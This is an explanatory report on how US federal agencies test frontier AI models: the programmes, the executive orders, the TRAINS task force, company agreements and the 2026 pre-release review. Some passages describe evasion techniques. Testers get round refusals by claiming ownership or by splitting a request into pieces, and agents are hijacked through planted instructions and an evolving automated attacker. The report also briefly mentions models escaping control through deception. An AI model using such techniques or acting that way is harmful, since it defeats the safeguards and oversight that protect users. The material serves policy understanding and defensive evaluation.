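# US government evaluation of advanced AI: programmes, expertise and organisation

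## What does it mean for the government to evaluate an AI model, and which agencies do it?

US federal agencies evaluate advanced AI by testing what the most capable general-purpose models can do and how easily people could misuse them. Specialists call these frontier models. Private companies build nearly all of them, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let the government test theirs. The tests concentrate on whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon.

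The work began under President Biden, who called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department set up a small office to carry them out. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but his administration kept the office, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the Center). In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 order), under which companies can offer their newest models for government review before release.

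### The kinds of test

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. One small task shows how the main tests of a model differ. Suppose a program that reads uploaded files has a bug that lets a specially built file take over the whole computer. An evaluator who knows where the bug is gives a model the code and asks it to find the bug.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task at all, such as finding a security flaw. The evaluator removes whatever might hold the model back, gives it the tools a human security tester would have, runs the task many times and marks each attempt against the known answer. In a harder version, the model must write a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. This is simple to mark because the exploit either gets into the machine or fails.

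Safeguards testing can use the same program, but the evaluator checks whether a criminal could get this help from the model as the company sells it. Companies' safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing suspicious accounts. The evaluator poses as a customer and asks for help breaking into a stranger's server. If the model refuses, she tries again, perhaps by claiming to own the server or by splitting the job into pieces that look harmless on their own. She records how much effort it takes to get the answer. Results for hacking are hard to judge because an owner who wants to repair the flaw would ask much the same question as a thief.

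A model that refuses every such request may still be able to find the flaw, and its refusals offer no protection once somebody steals the model or finds a wording that gets past the filter. If the evaluator measures capability with the safeguards on, a low score may reflect either inability or refusal. Developers therefore frequently give the Center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department laboratory to which the Center belongs. Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Center has assessed several of these from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

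Red-teaming is a method that evaluators can use for either purpose. The word comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI, it usually means attacking a model or its safeguards as an adversary would, but people use the term loosely. In-Q-Tel (2026), the non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, defined it on a workshop slide as a "time-bound evaluation of risks posed by AI systems", which would cover almost any test with a time limit. If a company says only that it red-teamed its model, readers can't tell what the testers measured.

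Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they already have. To measure it, evaluators might compare the performance of two groups of amateurs. Both groups get the faulty program, a search engine and free scanning tools, and one also gets the model. The result depends heavily on who takes part, because a model that makes a novice passable at finding bugs may not help a professional at all. Uplift comes closer to measuring real-world risk than a capability score does, but a trial with human subjects takes time and money, and developers may release a newer model before it ends.

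Pre-deployment access means that government testers get a model before the public does, while the company can still change it, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. NIST reported that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements with companies also cover assessment after release, which picks up problems that the earlier tests missed.

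### Why the government tests when companies already do

Every large developer tests its own models and publishes some of the results, but it cannot base a test on secret information it has never seen. To judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid or help with a chemical weapon, an evaluator has to know what real attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck, and much of that knowledge is classified. The Center's agreements of May 2026 therefore allow testing in classified environments, although outsiders cannot check those tests.

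A developer also has a financial interest in the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions, and some evidence suggests that outside testers find problems companies miss. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British government's AI Security Institute. The same documents credit none to the Center. This is weak evidence against the Center, which may have reported findings to the companies privately, but it means that the public evidence for independent testing comes more from British results than from American ones.

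The Center is also not fully independent, because developers supply the models on terms they have negotiated and can stop doing so. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company. If the results of an independent test stay inside the government, they can inform officials, but nobody else can use them to check the company's own account.

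The simplest of the reasons is comparison. Each company chooses its own tests and settings, so two companies' scores often can't be compared directly. Anyone can run a public test on a rival's released model, but only an outsider that all the companies trust can test their unreleased models or versions without safeguards. The Center has used this kind of comparison on a released model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Center ranked it against other models on nine public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The Center also used an unpublished test of its own, in which models had to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

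The same article argues that the market, rather than the government, should produce a standard set of tests, and that compulsory testing would slow American developers and could help them shut out open-source competitors. The concern about delay applies mainly to compulsory testing, which the United States does not have. A private laboratory could compare models and offer a good deal of independence, but it would still depend on the government for the classified part of the testing.

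### The agencies

The Center is the companies' main point of contact in the government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors, which are hidden routes by which someone could take control. It leads TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that lets experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health take part in the tests.

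The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agency's AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave it a role in helping companies secure their data centres and models, which could include joint testing.

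The Energy Department's relevant expertise is in its national laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the laboratories that design them, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Few people elsewhere would be able or allowed to say whether a model's answer about weapon design is right.

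The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covers areas from border control to protection against terrorism. It carries out all its duties under the June 2026 order through one of its components, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power stations, hospitals and other infrastructure. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow, but it has no comparable general power over private firms.

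The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) brings biologists and physicians to TRAINS because it is the parent of the National Institutes of Health. The June 2026 order deals with hacking, not biology or nuclear weapons, and names neither HHS nor the Energy Department. The Treasury ordinarily handles public finance and the stability of banks, but in the order Trump put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find. He also made it one of three departments responsible for working out the pre-release review.

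Treasury's role as a sector agency helps explain its place on that list. A sector agency is a federal agency responsible for a particular part of the economy or infrastructure. Treasury is responsible for finance, Energy for electricity, oil and gas, and HHS for health care. Federal law uses the term Sector Risk Management Agency for the department assigned to each branch of critical infrastructure. A sector agency need not test models itself, but it must understand a result well enough to tell a bank or a hospital what to do about it, which requires staff who know both the sector and the technology.

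The White House coordinates this work. Since October 2026 it has had a temporary Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI risks, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

### What an executive order can do

Almost all of this rests on presidential orders. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American politics, defines an executive order as a written directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Presidential memoranda work much the same way. A president can use either to set deadlines, choose which agency leads and make agencies share what they know, provided existing law allows the agencies to do the work.

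Only Congress can appropriate money, so the president cannot give agencies new funds by order. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is entirely "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency that receives a new task under such an order has to pay for it out of its existing budget or wait for Congress to provide funds. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of the Treasury's clearinghouse, for which the department had not specifically requested funds in the 2027 fiscal year.

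A president needs authority from a statute to bind private companies by order. When Biden required developers to report the training of very large models, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Trump's June 2026 order offers companies a voluntary procedure and does not require such reports. Under the order's terms, the section setting out this procedure cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

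According to Transformer, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 using export controls, which Congress has authorised it to impose. The Center, which is part of the same department, had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on the Center's findings.

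Orders are also easy to undo. Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 with a signature less than fifteen months after it was issued. A statute would be harder to remove. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require some models to be evaluated before release, but these were still proposals as of July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described them.

### Three names, and a new word for AI

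The Center began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Dropping "safety" from the name fitted a wider shift in focus under Trump, from whether AI systems act on human values to threats such as cyberattacks. The Center continued testing after the change, including joint work with the British institute under both names.

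The Center's third and present name, abbreviated CAISSI, dates from autumn 2026 and follows from a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434. Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Older regulations, contracts and orders keep their wording. NIST now uses the Center's new name in its news. The mandate barely changed, and the duties on foreign models, work with other agencies and international standards match those that the Department of Commerce published for CAISI almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

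In federal documents, "super intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence". The new term uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq, though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a separate definition to Congress. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more able than any human. A federal report from late 2026 on testing "super intelligence" may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

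## What were agencies told to test before June 2026, and what did they deliver?

Before June 2026, agencies took their instructions on AI testing mainly from three documents: Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a national security memorandum of October 2024 and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump has since cancelled the first two. The Center's agreements with companies and the TRAINS task force, which both date from Biden's last five months in office, continued after Trump cancelled the documents behind them.

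### Executive Order 14110

Much of the order's testing programme concerned "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

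A developer cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a provisional stand-in for danger. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report it, with the threshold set at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the general threshold for a model in less than twelve days.

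Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft, and share their red-teaming results. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to report whatever they had already found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. This part of the order did not require companies to give the government the model itself, so officials would have read the developers' own findings without being able to repeat the tests. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order.

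NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developers on red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. On 26 July 2024, the last day allowed, it released a first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Center later issued a second draft. NIST seems never to have finished the guidelines. Its list of the Center's announcements includes no final version, and its March 2026 summary of the Center's guidelines omits the document.

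The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's answers could create nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security threats, and to build them as far as its budget allowed. The order also asked for tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI systems, meaning models somewhat more capable than those that existed then. The result is hard to judge from public documents, but a year later Biden was still telling the department to "seek to develop" rapid tests for nuclear risks, which suggests it did not yet have everything the order had asked for.

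The order required sector agencies and the regulators of critical infrastructure to each send DHS an assessment, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, of how using AI might expose their sector to breakdowns, physical attacks or cyberattacks. It only encouraged independent regulators, which include the Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute. Since the assessments were about how a sector uses AI, for example in running a power grid, an agency could complete one without testing any model. The agencies submitted the first assessments in early 2024. The second round would have been due in late January 2025, about a week after the order was revoked.

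DHS had 180 days to report to the president on whether people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies and outside evaluators. It also had to say which types of model might pose the risk and recommend how the government should oversee them, including any requirements for safety evaluations. The department completed the report in April 2024 and published it in June.

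### The October 2024 memorandum

Executive Order 14110 left it unclear which agency would test companies' models. Biden settled this in National Security Memorandum 25 (White House, 2024), which divided the work according to the type of risk and whether testers needed classified information.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | Test at least two frontier models before release for help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behaviour | 180 days | Unclassified |
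| NSA | Build rapid tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days | Classified |
| Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to build rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days | Both |
| Energy | Complete a first nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 180 days | Both |
| Energy, DHS and the Center | Draw up a roadmap for classified tests on chemical and biological threats | 210 days | Classified |
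| Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for those tests | 270 days | Classified |

The memorandum took nuclear risk away from the Center altogether. Testing for it can involve restricted data (the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons), which the Energy Department controls. The department had to test models as it received them and, where appropriate, after modifications such as fine-tuning (further training) that might reveal more of their abilities. Tests of a developer's ordinary version can understate what someone who stole the model and modified it could do.

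For chemistry and biology, the agencies had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking an evaluation for a weapons programme, because one way to check a model's instructions for making a pathogen is to follow some of them in a laboratory. DHS was responsible for judging whether proposed tests were feasible and for interpreting the results. A classified annex covered further sensitive matters, which according to the White House included countering adversaries' use of AI.

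Besides weapons and hacking, the Center's voluntary tests were to cover threats to privacy, free expression and civil rights where appropriate. The Center also had 180 days to issue fuller guidance for developers. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that this guidance had to build on NIST's July draft by covering, among other things, how to measure dangerous capabilities and how to check whether safeguards work. The agency considering a model for intelligence or military use, not the Center, had to judge whether it was good enough.

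Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the results to the Center within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Center would tell the developer. The Center also had to report to the president at least once a year on the test results, whether the companies' fixes worked and how good the testing methods were. The Energy Department had to send him a similar report on nuclear risks. The memorandum did not order either agency to publish its report.

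All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest was in February 2025, and the first annual reports were due that July. The clearest evidence that agencies delivered is that NIST lists two joint pre-deployment tests by the Center and its British counterpart from around the end of 2024. The memorandum had asked for tests of two models. It is much harder to establish from outside whether the NSA and the Energy Department built their classified tests on time.

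### TRAINS

The memorandum's most visible product was the TRAINS task force. The Center announced it on 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed the memorandum, and has chaired it ever since. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces
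- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, part of HHS

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The founding list does not include the Treasury, and HHS takes part only through its medical research arm. The task force was thus built around experts in weapons, hacking and disease, and most of the departments responsible for particular industries were absent at the start.

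Members work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. When it was founded, the group covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. For example, a biologist from the National Institutes of Health can help write questions about pathogens for a test that the Center runs on a company's model, then advise on what the answers mean. The group is also meant to pass findings to the national security agencies that need them, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March.

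Those slides list the same departments and agencies as the founding announcement. But according to a note NIST added to the announcement, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The note does not list the new agencies, so it is unclear whether any of the missing sector agencies have joined.

### Is the memorandum still in force?

Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the section the same way in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Biden's memorandum therefore remained formally in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term.

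Biden's memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI for national security and to test companies' models for dangerous capabilities. NSPM-11 is mostly about AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. Its testing provisions are meant to ensure that those systems work, stay under control and cannot be switched off by a supplier. The Defense Department, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard testing methods for national security uses of AI. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

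The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention the Center or the Commerce Department, and it does not repeat the orders to test whether companies' models can help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex, which may cover some of this. Agencies can still run the tests under their ordinary legal powers, but they no longer have a published presidential instruction on which agency must test for which weapon, or by when.

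### What survived the change of president

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. That removed the presidential basis for the companies' compulsory reports and the yearly sector assessments. The Center remained, and the October memorandum still named it as the developers' point of contact. Its agreements with companies were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting rules.

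Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that role when he renamed the Center in June 2025. Under his direction, it is industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. NIST describes this role in much the same terms as Biden's memorandum did. But since June 2026 the Center's position has depended on the commerce secretary's instruction rather than the president's, so a later secretary could change it without the president's signature.

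The Center's priorities changed more than its role. By March 2026, NIST listed the Center's focus areas as spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and securing and protecting American systems. Privacy, discrimination and free expression, which Biden had included in the Center's voluntary tests, were no longer on the list. The Center continued to test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

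### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. An action plan has less force than an executive order because it recommends work and leaves the agencies to arrange it. Four of the plan's recommendations directly concern evaluation, and NIST reported its progress on each in its March 2026 slides.

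The first was to support the science of measuring AI models. NIST placed the Center's work on agent hijacking under this heading. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading email and editing files, and an attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it reads. The Center built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic documents written by other AI models, and tested whether agents working there would follow planted commands. It also built an automated attacker that uses evolutionary search, varying its attacks and developing the more successful ones further. The amount of searching needed to hijack a model measures its resistance. Fixed sets of attacks tend to make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker adapts. NIST credited the plan with some work that was already under way, since the Center had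 published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan existed.

The plan's second task was to build national security evaluations and keep them up to date, which the Center does with TRAINS. The third was to research whether frontier models from China follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. This task had a political side that Biden's instructions lacked. The Center has evaluated DeepSeek's models for both this and their abilities.

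The last of the four was to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. In early 2026 the Center published a draft on automated testing, open for comment until 31 March, and separate papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release. It also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies purchase. The papers cover how to run a sound test, but an agency using them still needs staff who can write good questions about its own field.

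By the end of March 2026, the Center had acted on all four, though the guidance on automated testing was still a draft. Other parts of the plan had moved more slowly. NIST still listed its revised risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI, as future work, and its standards for high-security AI data centres were at the planning stage.

### The agreements with companies

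Neither Biden nor Trump ordered companies to submit their models for testing before release. The Center obtains them through voluntary agreements, which began on 29 August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the Center access to its major new models before and after release. Each company would also work with the Center on research into evaluating and reducing risks, and the Center planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British institute.

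Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that a memorandum of understanding of this kind is not legally binding. The Center therefore cannot sue a company that delivers a model two days before launch or stops delivering models altogether.

The Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST. The new agreements allow evaluation before and after release, and let staff from other agencies take part. They also support testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would include testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump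 admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

The most detailed public description of what such agreements provide comes from the March 2026 slides, which predate the latest three agreements. NIST listed privileged access to models, confidential sharing of results and a waiver of the company's terms of service. Those terms normally forbid customers to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The waiver lets government testers try this without breaking the terms.

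The waiver is most useful when a model arrives with its safeguards intact. NIST says developers "frequently" reduce or remove them, which implies that they sometimes do not. NIST has not said which companies reduce or remove safeguards, or for which models.

The Center also has agreements with organisations that do not build frontier models, including the AI evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. These agreements give it access to unpublished benchmarks. A model cannot have learned the answers to an unpublished test from the internet, so these benchmarks are a useful check on scores from public ones.

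Most of what the Center and the companies share with each other stays private. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May 2026 that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or said what controls, if any, would follow from a bad result. The Center shares its findings with the developer to help it improve its safeguards, and with other agencies through TRAINS. It had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the announcements that NIST lists describe only a handful, mainly the joint tests with the British institute and the reports on DeepSeek. For most models, outsiders cannot tell what the Center found or whether the company changed anything as a result.

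Coverage also depends on which companies choose to sign. Meta, one of the largest American developers, had not signed by 24 June 2026, when Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was urging it to submit its models.

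## How does the pre-release review ordered in June 2026 work?

Under the June 2026 order, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected outside partners. Section 3 of the order describes this procedure in about a page and leaves most of the detail to the August framework, which the White House has not published. Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefings.

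### From Mythos to the signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners before releasing it more widely. The most capable models could now find flaws in crucial software that people had overlooked for years, and the partners were to use Mythos to strengthen their own defences first. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gives this as background to Trump's order. Under the order's procedure, a model goes first to the government, then to selected partners, and then to wider release.

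By May the White House had a draft of the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The plan was already voluntary, but the length of the review was still in dispute. One draft gave the government 90 days and some companies wanted less, according to ANI's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026).

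Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He was worried about the American lead over China, and told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed in private on 2 June. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews at some point and dropped them. It is not clear what changed in the twelve days after the postponement, but the signed order allows 30 days, compared with 90 in the draft.

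### What section 3 requires

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the director of the NSA) and DHS (through the director of CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the review. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (on behalf of the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser and the director of NIST (on behalf of the commerce secretary). The section does not mention the Center, so the three departments could choose whether to draw on its testing experience.

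Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold on those tests above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST and the Treasury are not on that list, although the Treasury helps to build the tests.

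In the Federal Register text, "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. Under any of these readings, the NSA's director has the main say over which models the review covers. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing its own model's results, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

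The departments' second task was to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. It has to let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days in the order come before the model's release to trusted partners, who get it before the public does, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access, so a company would still comply if it handed over a model two days before its partners got it. The order also sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch.

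The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not list the partners or specify how to qualify, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree. The partners' early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive security tools, including covered models.

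The last clause rules out compulsory licensing, so officials cannot use section 3 to block a launch. Because the clause applies only to "this section", it does not change agencies' powers under other laws.

The order also does not explain what should happen after a worrying result. Officials can warn the company and may be able to persuade it to delay the launch or strengthen its safeguards, but they would need a different law to force a delay.

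### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company is training a closed model, meaning it does not release the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). It plans to give access to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

On 5 January the company asks whether the model is likely to be covered. Asking is voluntary, and section 3 gives the NSA no power to demand an unfinished model. Testers run the classified benchmark, and on 22 January the NSA's director finds that the model passes the threshold.

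The government can get access to the model from 30 January, 30 days before the partners are due to receive it. The company supplies a nearly finished version, and several agencies test it in a high-security environment that logs who uses it. Meanwhile, the company and officials agree on a list of partners that includes a bank and an electricity supplier.

On 20 February the testers report that the model can break into a common type of industrial controller without human help. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, postpone the launch or carry on as planned. It chooses to add a filter. On 1 March it gives the model to the partners and lets them look for the same weakness in their own equipment. It releases the model to the public on 1 April.

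The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, so a late decision could shorten the time for testing. If the designation came on 15 February, testers would have two weeks unless the company delayed its launch. The company could also keep training the model during the review, and would then release a different version from the one the government had tested.

### What is known of the August framework

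A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, CBS News reported. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already seen a draft, and that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore publish the framework without declassifying anything.

White House staff went through the evaluation framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Meta attended even though, as of late June, it had not signed a testing agreement with the Center. Forlini called the document a "current draft" and was unsure whether it was final, so it may still have been open to changes.

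The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition seems broader than the order, which bases the designation on hacking ability alone. If the account is right, the framework could in principle cover a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, a danger the order's classified benchmark would not detect.

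The same people said that officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the framework limits which employees can use the model, although it is unclear whether this means government staff, the company's staff or both. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it. These precautions matter because a thief who copied an unreleased model would have it before anyone had prepared a defence.

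Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a late version gives a better picture of what customers will receive, but it leaves the company less time to fix any problems, which matters most when the results are bad.

After the briefing, it was still unclear who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know whether any foreign government would qualify. The answer matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute already tests American models under its own agreements. The British government did not respond to questions, and the European Union declined to comment.

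People in the industry told Semafor that companies officials had not invited might not volunteer for the framework because they knew too little about the procedure. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside it in any case. By September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

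The government was already reviewing models before the framework was ready. Forlini reported that it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, described a two-week period in which only approved organisations could use GPT-5.6. Nobody has published how officials and the company chose those organisations. De Mooy argued that this informal process had no published criteria or fixed timetable.

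A separate set of voluntary commitments has made faster public progress. On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

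The White House met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies check themselves and does not replace the pre-release review, for which the August framework gives officials early access to the models.

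### Open-weight models

Several news organisations reported in early August that the framework excludes open-weight models. Axios cited people briefed on the framework, and CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the exclusion would last "at least for now". GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises another press report, in which three people described a review limited to closed models.

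The reports agree, but all rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. The White House did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The order refers only to "AI models" and makes no exception for open ones, so the exclusion must come from the framework. The claim is well supported but will remain unconfirmed until the White House publishes the framework's text.

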